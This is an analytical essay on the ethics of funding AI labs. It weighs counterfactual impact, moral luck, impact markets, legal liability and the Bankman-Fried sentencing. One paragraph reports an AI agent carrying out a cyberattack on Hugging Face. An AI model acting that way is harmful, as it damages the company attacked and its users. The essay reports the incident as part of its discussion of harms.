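Based on the 2017 record, the grant was a defensible gamble with an incomplete justification. Open Philanthropy did not show that it was a good decision, though Fowler's criticism did not prove it plainly bad. If Open Philanthropy's staff privately considered whether the grant would accelerate AI development, their only fault was in what they published. If they never considered it, they made the kind of mistake Karnofsky later said he wanted to avoid, missing an issue that people outside OpenAI would probably have raised if asked a few questions.

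### Judged with later knowledge

The partnership did not give safety-minded people lasting power over OpenAI. Some participants in the 2024 dispute thought the mistake was losing the board seat, not paying for it. One of them said that about half of the board came from the AI safety world at the start of 2023, and none of it did a year later. Open Philanthropy might have tried harder to keep a seat. But Altman could threaten to take the company's staff elsewhere, so another safety-minded board member might not have helped.

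What Karnofsky achieved before he left is harder to judge because board meetings are private. The person who described Altman's attitude said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to think about them. This is a modest claim from a friendly source. OpenAI created its for-profit arm while he was a director, and the public record does not show whether he resisted the change, improved its terms or simply agreed to it.

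Critics also cite an exchange from 2022, after Karnofsky had left the board. When someone raised the subject of OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, which forbid former employees to criticise the company, he replied that he did not know whether OpenAI used them and had not signed one himself. The critics thought he could have asked his contacts there. He no longer had a duty to oversee OpenAI, so the exchange is weak evidence of how he had behaved as a director, but it does suggest that five years of close ties had not kept him well informed.

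The grant may also have benefited OpenAI in ways beyond the $30 million. One later commenter argued that OpenAI had gained an endorsement that helped it recruit, and had avoided open opposition from an influential group of people who might otherwise have denounced it. Open Philanthropy did not count either effect as a downside in its published reasoning.

A funder who knew all this in advance would have had little reason to accept the same terms, unless Karnofsky achieved much more in private than anyone has shown. The benefit counted as 100 in the calculation did not occur, so the grant's value is whatever good he did in his four years on the board, minus the harm from acceleration, whose size people still dispute. In hindsight, the grant seems to have failed at its main purpose, whether or not it did harm overall.

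The two judgements differ over *p*, the chance that the influence would last long enough to matter. In 2017 a reasonable person could have thought *p* high enough to justify the grant, and later events suggest that either it was low or Open Philanthropy was unlucky. The other weaknesses do not depend on what happened later. By the day it published its reasons, Open Philanthropy had left out acceleration, relied on advisers who worked for the lab, and paid for three years of a partnership it might need for twenty. These would still be weaknesses if Altman had not returned in November 2023 and the directors who fired him had kept control. People would then probably call the grant one of the shrewdest in the history of philanthropy, and hardly anyone would ask what Open Philanthropy had thought about acceleration.

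## Is the outcome known, and how much of it did the funders cause?

A critic who judges the early funders by results needs to know what the result is and how much of it the funders caused. People dispute both. The AI race is still going on, and some funders think it would have gone much the same way without them.

A funder's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without her money or endorsement. Suppose a woman pays $1,000 for a village well. If the village would otherwise have had no well, her impact is the whole well. If a neighbour was about to pay for it, her impact is whatever he did with the $1,000 he kept. We can't observe what would have happened if she hadn't paid, so any estimate of her impact is partly a guess about what other people would have done.

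### Would someone else have paid?

DeepMind's first big investor was probably the hardest to replace. Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying, "Finding initial funding for this was very hard." The angel investor who wrote that post admits that he would have turned DeepMind down too, because it had no product and no path to revenue. He gives no source for the quotation, but McDowell reports that Hassabis told a similar story at Stanford in 2026. DeepMind's entire funding was once a couple of million dollars, and the founders took no salary. For months their program could not win a point at the video game Pong, and Hassabis wondered whether they had started ten or twenty years too early, but the program eventually won a point and later whole games.

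If the money had run out before that, DeepMind would have had little to show another investor. So DeepMind may well have needed Founders Fund's $2.3 million to survive. The investment's effect on AI as a whole is less clear. Hassabis says he would have found a way to work on AI in a university or elsewhere. But Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying he expected to have the field to himself for four or five years, which suggests no similar company was ready to take DeepMind's place.

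Money was easier to find by 2013. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese history of the lab, reports that the third round raised $25 million, including $13.6 million from Solina Chau on behalf of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. Founders Fund, DeepMind's largest backer, withdrew from that round, and DeepMind only just managed to replace it. Tallinn's fund, with about 1% of the company, would have been easier to replace. By the time Google bought DeepMind, Facebook had offered more than Google did, according to an online *Book review* of Mallaby's biography.

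Moskovitz, whose foundation works closely with Open Philanthropy, has defended the 2017 grant to OpenAI in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, including one about Altman's relaxed attitude to the grant. After going back over messages from the time and talking to Karnofsky, he put the chance that OpenAI would not have started up without the grant at "effectively 0%". He is surely right, but this settles little, because OpenAI had already been running for more than a year by then.

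Moskovitz also thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have created its for-profit arm and raised money from investors sooner, or that its first donors might have given more. If the grant delayed OpenAI's move to for-profit funding, it may have slowed the AI race slightly. Moskovitz hoped it had, and doubted that it had sped AI up.

Another forum user asked whether OpenAI might have run out of money before it achieved anything impressive enough to win Microsoft's $1 billion in 2019. The user compared research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a winning ball, which stands for an extremely impressive model. A $30 million grant pays for 30 more draws, and the chance that at least one of them wins is:

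1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

That would be a large effect for a lab with no other money. But the extra draws make a difference only if every other draw fails, so if other people have paid for *N* draws, the grant adds 0.99ᴺ × 26% to the chance of success.

| Other money available | Chance of success without the grant | Chance with the grant | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26% | 26 |
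| $100 million | 63.4% | 72.9% | 9.5 |
| $300 million | 95.1% | 96.4% | 1.3 |
| $1 billion | 99.996% | 99.997% | 0.001 |

The second row fits OpenAI better than the last row. Moskovitz thought the last row was closer because the original funders had pledged up to $1 billion, but OpenAI collected only about a seventh of that, roughly $100 million of it from other donors. There were replacement donors, however, such as Hoffman, who stepped in when Musk stopped giving. If there was an 80% chance that someone like him would have supplied the $30 million instead, the grant's effect in the second row falls from 9.5 points to 1.9.

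Moskovitz called the urn a bad analogy. As a board member at Vicarious, he had watched investors fund a pure research lab because they were excited by its story and small milestones. By the same reasoning, OpenAI would have needed only enough progress to raise another $30 million, not a spectacular success, to survive. This is a fair point about survival, but Vicarious never led the field, so its experience is weaker evidence of what a lab needs to get to the front.

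The calculation also leaves out speed. A lab that makes 20 draws a year waits five years on average for a winning ball, while one that makes 30 waits three years and four months. Extra money can therefore bring a breakthrough sooner even if the lab was bound to make it eventually.

Two of Anthropic's investors disagree about how easily it could have found other money. Tallinn thinks that in most alternative worlds venture capitalists would have funded it from the start, perhaps at a better valuation. In his view, the founders simply didn't want the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. Anj Midha remembers a harder search. According to the podcast page for 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), 21 of 22 venture capital firms turned Anthropic down. According to Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic*, a summary of that interview, Midha introduced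 the founders to all 22 firms, and most of them asked what GPT-3 was. Anthropic cut its fundraising target from $500 million to $100 million.

The summary puts Bankman-Fried in that first round, but Tallinn says Bankman-Fried came in later, so the summary may mix up different rounds. Both investors also have a reason to remember events as they do. Midha looks more perceptive if nearly everyone else refused, and Tallinn looks less responsible if nobody needed him.

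Both accounts could still be mostly true. If each firm had a 1 in 22 chance of saying yes and decided independently, asking 50 more firms would have given Anthropic a 1 − (21/22)⁵⁰, or about 90%, chance of at least one acceptance. But firms that had never heard of GPT-3 were refusing for the same reason, so their decisions were not independent. A single acceptance also might not have brought in $100 million. Tallinn points out that venture capitalists have funded several other companies founded by former OpenAI staff, but any that started after ChatGPT came out had a much easier case to make to investors.

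Tallinn was therefore probably harder to replace in early 2021 than he suggests. Without him, Anthropic might have started with less money or different owners. Anthropic announced that a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital joined its board with the third funding round in 2023. If venture capitalists had led the first round, they might have had a seat two years earlier. The early funders may therefore have affected who controlled Anthropic more than whether it existed.

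### Endorsement, access and the race itself

An endorsement is harder to replace than money. A venture capital firm could have invested as much as Tallinn did, but it could not have reassured a worried engineer that someone who had spent years warning about AI thought Anthropic was worth backing. It is unclear, even to Tallinn, how much his endorsement helped Anthropic recruit.

Greenblatt, who defended the OpenAI grant, thought recruitment mattered far more than money there too. He guessed that people from effective altruism and similar circles had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years by working at OpenAI. He did not think the grant was the reason most of them worked there. But if the grant accounted for 5% of their effect, an invented figure, the endorsement alone would have brought powerful AI forward by between nine days and eight weeks. Laing replied that if Greenblatt's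 estimate was close to accurate, the grant looked even worse than he had thought.

Funders can also affect a race through what they learn. Musk and Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans at a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX. They then backed OpenAI, and Hassabis felt they had double-crossed him, according to a passage from Mallaby quoted in the *Book review*. Musk had owned only about 3% of DeepMind, so his knowledge of the lab may have done more to start the race than his money.

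Even a funder whose money was essential to a lab may have made little difference to the AI race, if the race would have happened without that lab. Mallaby leans towards thinking the race was inevitable. His reviewer is not convinced, because Musk and Altman seem to have started competing with DeepMind for reasons unrelated to China, and because countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China have agreed to limit nuclear weapons. The blogger henryaj suspects in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that American labs helped to create the Chinese competition they now cite as a reason to hurry. A Chinese lab, spurred on by the American labs' efforts, has released an open model that is nearly as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and costs far less.

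### "Someone else would have done it"

If Tallinn is right that Anthropic would have raised the same money without him, his investment made almost no difference, but he still helped pay for what Anthropic did. A shop assistant who steals $50 from the till, knowing that a colleague was about to take it, is still a thief, even though the shop would have lost the money anyway. Likewise, Talbert's two assassins are both to blame, although neither changed whether their victim died.

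The excuse also becomes absurd when everyone can use it. If ten investors each know that the other nine would cover any gap, each can truthfully say that she made no difference, although together they paid for the whole lab.

People who judge acts by their consequences have a reasonable answer. They can say that theft is wrong in itself, but buying shares is wrong only if it leads to harm. If a funder's refusal to invest would have prevented no harm, it would only have kept her from being involved in it. It might even have made things worse, by leaving the shares to someone who didn't care about safety and wouldn't have given the profits to charity.

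Bernard Williams invented a well-known case of this kind. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, can take a job at a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, a more eager chemist will take the job and do more harm. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total good they produce, seems to imply that George should accept. Williams objected that this reasoning leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do.

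Both sides can accept that a funder's decision can be less harmful, and so easier to justify, if someone else would have funded the lab anyway, even though she still contributed to the outcome. But she can use this to justify her decision only if she had reason at the time to expect a replacement. Someone who invested in DeepMind in 2010, when almost everyone was refusing, had little reason to think that the next investor would say yes.

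The same argument also reduces the credit a funder can claim. If another investor would have saved DeepMind, Thiel made no difference to its scientific discoveries. If Anthropic would have existed without Tallinn, so would most of its safety research. Tallinn can still take credit for anything a replacement would not have done, such as arguing for a board member who shared his worries.

### What has happened so far

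By December 2026, AI labs are clearly in a race. In an April interview transcribed by Versolexis, Hassabis said that three or four leading labs were starting to pull away from the rest, partly because their AI tools help them build the next models. McDowell reported in June that he worries about a "race to the bottom" between these labs. Huxiu reported that he stepped down as chief executive in August and that Google would absorb his lab without appointing a new chief executive.

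The race has also made at least one lab hurry. AI companies used to be fairly cautious about releasing new models, but according to the *Book review*, OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. So Anthropic's funders may have contributed to the haste even though the lab was holding Claude back.

Haste makes harm more likely, but the worst harms people fear have not happened. Hassabis said in an April interview that he worried about criminals or other bad actors misusing AI and about keeping more autonomous systems under control. He agreed with Stephen Hawking that people might not get a second chance. He also expects AI to destroy many jobs, though he thinks new jobs have usually followed in the past. Studies disagree about how extensive job losses have been so far.

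Some harm has occurred. henryaj describes an AI agent's cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff tried to investigate with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM 5.2, an open model they could run on their own computers. The incident was serious but far smaller than the catastrophe that Musk and Tallinn feared, and it would be very hard to trace to any early funder.

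The benefits are easier to see. In half a century of laboratory work, scientists determined the structures of about 150,000 proteins. DeepMind used its AlphaFold program to predict the structures of about 200 million and put them online for free. Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, told the Stanford audience that three million researchers use AlphaFold. He said that before it succeeded, most people thought a solution was at least ten or twenty years away. New medicines are still mostly a hope. He expects his drug company, Isomorphic Labs, to need another five to ten years to complete its drug design system, and clinical trials take years more.

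The labs' safety research is harder to judge, because some of it has made AI both safer and more powerful. Christiano and Amodei helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They intended it to make AI do what people want, but it also turned language models into useful assistants. henryaj counts it among the discoveries that brought the feared technology closer, while admitting that all this might have happened anyway.

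### Is faster AI a bad result?

Many people want AI to go faster, though critics of the race usually assume that speeding it up was harmful. Harry Stebbings, who interviewed Hassabis in April, worried that his mother, who has multiple sclerosis, would have to wait a decade for a new drug to get through trials. If AI brings cures forward by a year, it helps everyone who would have died or got worse during that year. Thiel feared in 2009 that intelligent machines would arrive too slowly, so by his own standard a faster race may be a success. Tallinn remembers an event in San Francisco where leading technology executives talked about creating "lots of externalities", meaning effects on other people, as if those could only be good.

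People who want to slow down can reply that a year's delay only postpones a cure, while a catastrophe might leave nobody to cure. That reply is strong if the danger is large and a slower pace would reduce it, but weaker if the danger is tiny, because people who die waiting never get the cure.

Since the greatest harms and benefits may both lie ahead, a verdict "by results" in 2026 is partly a forecast. Take two critics who agree about everything that has happened so far. Both value a good future with AI at 50 and a disaster at −1,000, but one puts the chance of disaster at 2% and the other at 10%. The first gets:

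0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 29

The second gets:

0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −55

So one of them thinks the labs have been good for the world and the other thinks they have been bad, although both have seen the same results.

### A verdict that depends on its date

Someone who judged by results in 2020 would have thought well of most of the early funders. DeepMind was famous for mastering Go, and Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board. Many people's only complaint would have been that the funders worried too much. The journalist Dylan Matthews went to an effective altruism conference in 2015 and dismissed the talk of dangerous AI because it seemed weird. According to henryaj, he now says he got it wrong.

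| When the critic judges | What the critic sees | Likely verdict by results |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Scientific successes and fairly cautious labs | Favourable to DeepMind's and OpenAI's funders, while Anthropic does not yet exist |
| December 2026 | Great benefits, an intense race and limited harm | Divided, depending mostly on what the critic expects next |
| After a disaster caused by a lab in a hurry | Deaths that a slower race might have prevented | Harsh, even towards funders who were careful |
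| After a lab makes powerful AI safe and cures follow | Lives saved, perhaps years earlier than otherwise | Admiring, even towards funders who were careless |

Even the last two verdicts could change. Investigators might trace the disaster to a lab that none of these funders had backed, and people would then argue about whether the older labs had provoked it. A disaster could also follow a decade of cures. What Thiel knew in 2010 and what Open Philanthropy considered in 2017 are the same in every row. Anyone who thinks that results change how much blame a funder deserves must therefore choose a date after which results no longer count, or accept that the blame can keep rising and falling long after the funder's death.

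## Should funders be rewarded and punished by results?

How people treat the early funders now will affect what later funders do. So, separately from what the early funders deserve, we can ask which way of treating them leads to better decisions. A practice can be unfair and still useful. A restaurant that docks its waiters' pay for every broken plate will sometimes punish a waiter whom a customer bumped into, but it may end up with fewer broken plates.

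The main advantage of judging funders by results is that outsiders can see the results. Few people know what Founders Fund's partners discussed in 2010, but what became of DeepMind is public. Results are also hard to explain away. A funder who expects critics to grade her reasoning can learn to write impressive memos, but they won't change the outcome if a lab causes a disaster. And if she could lose money or reputation when a lab does harm, she has a selfish reason to look for dangers she would rather ignore.

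Stephen Fowler relied on that last argument when he attacked the 2017 grant to OpenAI. He wrote that decision-makers who face no repercussions have no "skin in the game". One reader doubted that repercussions would change much, since many of these people already thought AI might kill them and everyone they knew. Another thought the prospect of being excluded by their peers seven years later was too remote to sway anybody. Someone else replied that people worry about their professional reputations all the time.

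That answer seems right, but the threat works only if the funder expects the harm to come to light while she still cares about her reputation. It can't deter her from risking human extinction, because nobody would be left to punish her.

### The grants nobody made

Punishing bad results also discourages good gambles. Suppose a grant officer can fund a safe project that will do 1 unit of good, or a risky one with a 20% chance of doing 20 units and an 80% chance of doing nothing. The risky project's expected value is 0.2 × 20 = 4 units, four times that of the safe one. But if her employer sacks officers whose projects fail, she will choose the safe one.

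An employer is unlikely to sack a grant officer for turning down good projects, because nobody will hear of them. A participant in the dispute over the 2017 grant argued that turning a project down is also a bet, and that people would have to reward and punish those bets too to get the incentives right. In practice, people notice only the grants that funders make. An officer who wants to look wise therefore has reason to make a few safe grants and turn down the risky, valuable ones. The same participant suspected that Open Philanthropy's real failing in recent years was making too few uncertain bets, and thought more fear of failure was the last thing it needed.

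Refusals to invest get equally little attention. If Anthropic does great harm, a judge who looks only at results will have to praise the venture capital firms that turned it down, even those that knew so little about AI that they had to ask what GPT-3 was.

The participant suggested tolerating funders who waste money in ways they can't easily justify, and punishing only those who back something that was clearly likely to do serious harm. This compromise would leave room for long shots, but it requires critics to judge the risk as it looked beforehand.

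### Giving that expects to fail

The best-known defence of long shots is Holden Karnofsky's *Hits-based giving* (2016), published eleven months before the OpenAI grant. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. He would be equally happy with a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 early deaths and one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He also thought that much of the best philanthropy had been a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. For example, the Rockefeller Foundation paid for crop research that led to the Green Revolution, which people often credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill.

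A funder who follows this strategy will fail most of the time, so punishing each failure would make the strategy unworkable. Karnofsky also rejected several rules that would screen out unusual ideas. Open Philanthropy would not insist on strong evidence, defer to experts or put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest. It would keep the number of decision-makers small, because a compromise among many people is unlikely to produce anything extraordinary.

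These habits are riskier when a project can harm other people, because the doubters may be the only ones who have noticed the danger. Suppose ten funders independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If nobody else will back a project, a funder should therefore wonder whether she has misjudged it. On Karnofsky's approach, she may instead take their refusal as a sign of a neglected opportunity.

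Karnofsky took harm into account by advising funders to consider the worst plausible case when deciding how cautious to be. Expected value, if calculated properly, also includes bad outcomes. But he noted that he had chosen his historical examples for the size of their impact, whether or not it was good. The main difficulty with a grant to an AI lab is judging whether its impact is good.

Results are a fairer test when a funder makes many grants. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study of how often this kind of giving succeeds. If each grant has a 10% chance of being a hit, a funder with 50 independent grants has only a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of having no hits, so having none would be strong evidence against the funder. The same test is almost useless for rare disasters. If each grant has a 1% chance of causing one, a funder still has a 60% chance of making 50 grants without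 a disaster and looking safe.

### When success pays and harm costs nothing

Some people have proposed paying for good results directly. In an impact market, investors buy certificates in a charitable project at the start. If the project succeeds, a foundation or rich donor buys the certificates from them, so they profit. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* compares this to venture capital for charity.

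Impact markets have a flaw, which is that a certificate can't be worth less than nothing. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, point out that the certificates of a project that did terrible harm are worth the same as those of a project that did nothing. Investors might therefore pay a high price for a project that all of them expect to do more harm than good. Denis Drescher, who helped design such a market, acknowledged a related problem in the discussion of *being an individual alignment grantmaker*, which is that a project can look neutral on average even though it is bound to turn out either extremely good or extremely bad.

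Here is an invented example. A project has a 30% chance of doing $100 million of good, a 20% chance of doing $200 million of harm and a 50% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value to the world is:

0.3 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = −$10 million

A funder puts in $1 million and will receive $20 million if the project succeeds. Her expected profit is:

0.3 × 20 − 1 = $5 million

So she should fund it if she cares only about money, although the world would be better off if she didn't. The table shows her expected profit under other rules.

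| Rule | Her expected profit |
|---|---|
| She gets $20 million for success and pays nothing for harm | $5 million |
| She also loses a $10 million deposit if the project does harm | $3 million |
| She pays for a fifth of any harm, just as she receives a fifth of any benefit | −$3 million |
| Buyers pay no more than a fifth of what the project was worth beforehand, and estimate this correctly | −$1 million |
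| The same cap, but buyers overestimate what the project was worth | $0.8 million |

The deposit is too small to work. A fifth of the harm is $40 million, which many funders couldn't or wouldn't put up in advance. One reader of Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's post suggested making project founders buy insurance that would cover all the harm. The insurer would then have to estimate the danger, and would lose money if it was careless. But founders would have to buy the policy at the start, because a project that has already succeeded is cheap to insure.

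The cap in the last two rows is meant to combine both kinds of judgement. A buyer pays according to the project's result or its expected value beforehand, whichever is lower. If buyers know that the project's expected value was −$10 million, they pay nothing even when it succeeds. But Ofer and Cotton-Barratt warn that hindsight bias will inflate buyers' estimates. Suppose that, after seeing a success, buyers think the project had a 50% chance of succeeding and only a 10% chance of doing harm. They will then value it at 0.5 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = $30 million and pay the funder $6 million, which makes a bad gamble profitable (0.3 × 6 − 1 = 0.8). Some buyers may also ignore the cap and pay for whatever they like, and one rich buyer is enough to raise the price.

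Drescher and his colleagues replied that prize contests have the same flaw but don't routinely cause catastrophes. They also ran their market on their own server, where they could delete any dangerous project. They thought the benefits would be large because funders could wait to see which projects worked, instead of assessing ten for every one that succeeded.

Early funders can face this problem without an impact market, because ordinary shares work the same way. If a lab does more damage than it can pay for, its shareholders normally lose only what they invested. Lawmakers limited shareholders' liability partly to encourage risky new businesses, and for most businesses this works tolerably well. A bad restaurant closes before it can do much damage, and customers who get food poisoning can sue. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt worry more about projects whose harm is hard to reverse, such as those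 that speed up AI or intensify competition between labs.

Donors don't get shares, but they can gain influence and a reputation for foresight. Moskovitz and Tuna gave up the profits from their Anthropic stake, which removes the financial incentive, but they can still hope to have backed the right lab.

### How the law treats bad results

American law mostly protects people who make careful decisions about other people's money. Courts used to judge each of a trust's investments separately, which encouraged trustees to avoid risky investments and, according to Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2018), gave them a perverse reason not to diversify. Every state has since adopted the prudent investor rule, under which trustees manage risk across the whole portfolio. Courts must judge a trustee's decision by the circumstances at the time, not by hindsight. The official comment on the Colorado Revised Statutes'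 *Reviewing compliance* (1995) explains that "trustees are not insurers" and that the standard is "ex ante, not ex post". Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Reviewing Compliance*, a court cannot treat failure to match a stock index as evidence against a trustee.

Charitable foundations get similar protection when they invest. They can owe a tax on investments that jeopardise their charitable purpose, but the IRS's *Private foundation* explains that an investment that was proper when made stays proper even if it loses money.

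Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that company directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that a decision would help the company, and it won't hold them liable just because the decision failed. They lose this protection if they had a personal stake in the decision or were grossly careless about informing themselves. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, who had approved its sale after a two-hour meeting. The price was well above the shares' market price, but the directors had hardly looked into what the company was worth.

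If people treated funders the same way, an investor who studied a lab properly would get the benefit of the doubt, however badly the lab behaved later. An investor who hadn't studied the lab would not, even if it did well. People would examine the 2017 grant more closely because of Karnofsky's family and household ties to OpenAI, unless people without such ties had approved it.

But these rules protect people who manage money for someone who shares in the gains. A trust's profit on one stock makes up for its loss on another because both belong to the same beneficiaries. A funder's successful malaria programme doesn't compensate people harmed by an AI lab she also funded. So while the prudent investor rule is a good model for deciding whether Open Philanthropy wasted its donors' money, it is a poor guide to how much danger Open Philanthropy could impose on everyone else.

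The law is often stricter about danger to outsiders. Under strict liability, a company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for any damage it causes to the neighbours, however careful it was. This gives it a reason to blast less often as well as more carefully. Holding the company liable doesn't require blaming it, so strict liability makes sense even to someone who thinks luck never affects blame.

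Strict liability would stop funders from taking the gamble in the table, because having to pay for all $200 million of harm would turn their expected profit into an expected loss of $35 million. It would also stop some good projects. Suppose another project has a 60% chance of the same benefit and a 10% chance of the same harm. It is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = $40 million to the world, but the funder expects to lose 0.1 × 200 + 1 − 0.6 × 20 = $9 million, because she would pay for all of the harm and receive only a fifth of the benefit. A donor, who receives none of the benefit, would have even more reason to refuse. Strict liability therefore makes more sense for the labs than for their early funders, because the labs control the danger and earn far more from success. Investors would still bear some of the loss through the value of their shares.

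### Stolen money that made a profit

Sam Bankman-Fried, an early funder of Anthropic, asked a court for credit because his investments had gone well. He had taken billions of dollars from FTX's customers and spent some of it on investments, including about $500 million on Anthropic. By his sentencing in March 2024, that stake was worth an estimated $1.4 billion, according to White's *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried*. His lawyers argued that the loss was zero because customers would get their money back. According to Axios' *FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison* (2024), repayment was possible largely because of the Anthropic investment.

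Judge Lewis Kaplan rejected the argument. He compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas, bets it and wins, and said such a thief is "not entitled to a discount on the sentence". Kaplan also called full repayment speculative. The Nation's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Hallucinations of Grandeur* notes that even with full repayment, customers would get only what their holdings had been worth in November 2022, before cryptocurrency prices recovered. Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years.

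An appeals court upheld Sam Bankman-Fried's conviction in June 2026. According to White's *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal*, the court ruled that whether the assets had gained value was "irrelevant as to whether he committed fraud". Someone who lies to get other people's money commits fraud even if he expects to pay it all back.

Letting profits cancel a fraud would be arbitrary, because Bankman-Fried's guilt would then depend on when the people running the bankruptcy sold FTX's shares in Anthropic. The stake of about 8% would have been worth $140 billion at the end of Anthropic's first day of trading, or $35 billion if new shares had diluted it by three-quarters. Even the lower figure is more than three times the $11 billion that customers, investors and lenders lost.

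Kaplan did give some weight to results. The federal sentencing guidelines tie a fraudster's sentence to the size of the loss, and a loss above $550 million raised Bankman-Fried's score by 30 points. Kaplan called the guidelines' loss table "a debatable proposition" and said that its brackets had no real empirical basis. So the harm counted against Bankman-Fried while his lucky investments didn't count in his favour, which is the reverse of an impact market. Bankman-Fried has since asked the Supreme Court to review the case and, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, to decide whether evidence of victims' losses belongs in such trials. He has a point about consistency, since if later gains are irrelevant to whether someone committed fraud, it isn't obvious why later losses should be relevant.

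The case is not evidence of whether Anthropic was a good investment, because the crime concerned where the money came from. But Kaplan's reasoning applies to any funder who takes a risk that other people never agreed to. A lucky result doesn't excuse taking the risk, and treating it as an excuse would encourage others to gamble. The prosecutor warned that Bankman-Fried would do it again if he thought the mathematics justified it. Kaplan also feared that he would reoffend, and described him as willing to "flip a coin" over the survival of civilisation if the odds were very slightly in his favour, as reported in Blockworks' *SBF's ambitions went too far, judge says when handing down 25-year sentence*. If someone took that bet ten times, with a 51% chance of winning each time, civilisation would have about a 0.1% chance of surviving.

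### Reviews, removals and critics

One person who argued about the 2017 grant proposed holding a blameless review when a decision goes wrong. This practice began in medicine and aviation, and Google's engineers also use it. The reviewers assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, and they look for the causes of the failure without accusing anyone. If people expect punishment, they hide their mistakes, so nobody learns from them.

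Another participant objected that blameless reviews work inside a company, where managers can make staff explain what happened, and asked who could make Karnofsky do that. Moskovitz and Tuna supplied the money for the 2017 grant, so they could ask for a review. Nobody is in that position with Thiel or Tallinn, who invested through their own funds. A blameless review also assumes good faith, so it would be the wrong way to investigate someone like Bankman-Fried.

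Removing the people involved, as Fowler wanted, can protect future decisions even if nobody was at fault, just as an airline may ground a pilot while it investigates a crash. But critics pointed out that mistakes are common in a field as treacherous as AI. If every serious mistake ended a career, beginners would always be in charge, and the people who had learned most from failure would be gone. Removal makes more sense after repeated mistakes, or when someone has hidden what they knew.

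A third suggestion was to judge leaders by how they treated people who disagreed with them. Leaders who say that a decision is hard and that they can see why others would choose differently might reasonably keep their jobs if they turn out to be wrong. Those who used their influence to silence critics, or made them look stupid, should go if the critics were right. Leaders can follow this rule without predicting the future, and it encourages people to speak up before the harm happens. But a funder can listen politely to every critic and then ignore them all. The rule also can't help much when critics stay quiet, as some newcomers did in 2017.

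A funder could combine these remedies by promising staff a blameless review of honest mistakes and making clear that anyone who concealed a warning would be fired. Staff would then have less to fear from a bad result than from a bad record of how they reached the decision.

### What to write down before giving

All this depends on knowing what the funder thought at the time, which later interviews can't reliably establish. Open Philanthropy probably has better evidence about the 2017 grant than it has published. Karnofsky explained in 2016 that staff usually recommended grants in internal documents, which other people later rewrote for the public. He didn't want staff to avoid good but complicated grants just because they would be hard to explain to outsiders. This precaution is sensible, but it means a fair reviewer would need to see the internal document.

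In a useful record, the funder would state what she hoped to achieve, how likely she thought it was, and what she would otherwise have done with the money. She would describe the worst plausible result and the steps that could lead to it, such as a rival hurrying to catch up. She would also list the strongest objections she had heard, who made them and why she went ahead anyway, and disclose any personal ties to the lab. If publishing the record would embarrass the lab, she could leave a dated copy with an outside auditor. Her lawyers may advise against writing any of this down, since a candid record could help someone sue her. People who want honest records should therefore judge a funder more harshly for keeping no record than for keeping one that turns out to be mistaken.

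She should keep similar notes on some of the projects she rejects. A reviewer could then check whether she was missing good opportunities, and she would find it harder to appear wise by funding nothing.

Numerical risk estimates are especially useful when a funder makes many grants. Suppose she estimates that each of 40 independent projects has a 5% chance of doing serious harm. She should expect about two to do so. If six or more did, either she was very unlucky (the chance is about 1.4% if her estimates were right) or her estimates were too low. A reviewer could reach that conclusion without deciding whether any single grant had been careless.

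Funders of AI labs make too few large bets to be judged on those alone, but they can also predict smaller events along the way. In 2017 Open Philanthropy could have written down the chances that OpenAI would take money from profit-seeking investors within three years and that Karnofsky would leave its board within five. Both had happened by the end of 2021, so Open Philanthropy could have checked its estimates then, without waiting to learn how AI would turn out.

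## What should funders feel and do once harm seems likely?

Most of the early funders are still rich and well connected, so they can act. Some now say that the labs they backed are moving dangerously fast. Even a funder who chose carefully has to decide how to feel about her role and what to do next.

Bernard Williams thought people can have reason to feel bad about harm that was not their fault. In "Moral Luck", which Information Philosopher reproduces, he described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. A passenger in the cab would be horrified too, but only the driver would feel what Williams called agent-regret, because he was the one driving. Williams thought people could feel it only about their own actions, or at most about actions in which they saw themselves as participants. So an investor who thinks of a lab as partly her own project might feel it about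 what the lab does, while one who thinks of her shares as just a bet probably won't.

The driver's friends will tell him he couldn't have helped it, and they should. But Williams thought people would have some doubts about a driver who accepted this too readily. The driver may also want to do something for the child's family. Compensation doesn't always express agent-regret, though, because people also pay just so the victim isn't left with the cost. So we can't infer from a large gift to AI safety how the donor feels about the lab she funded.

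### More than blame requires

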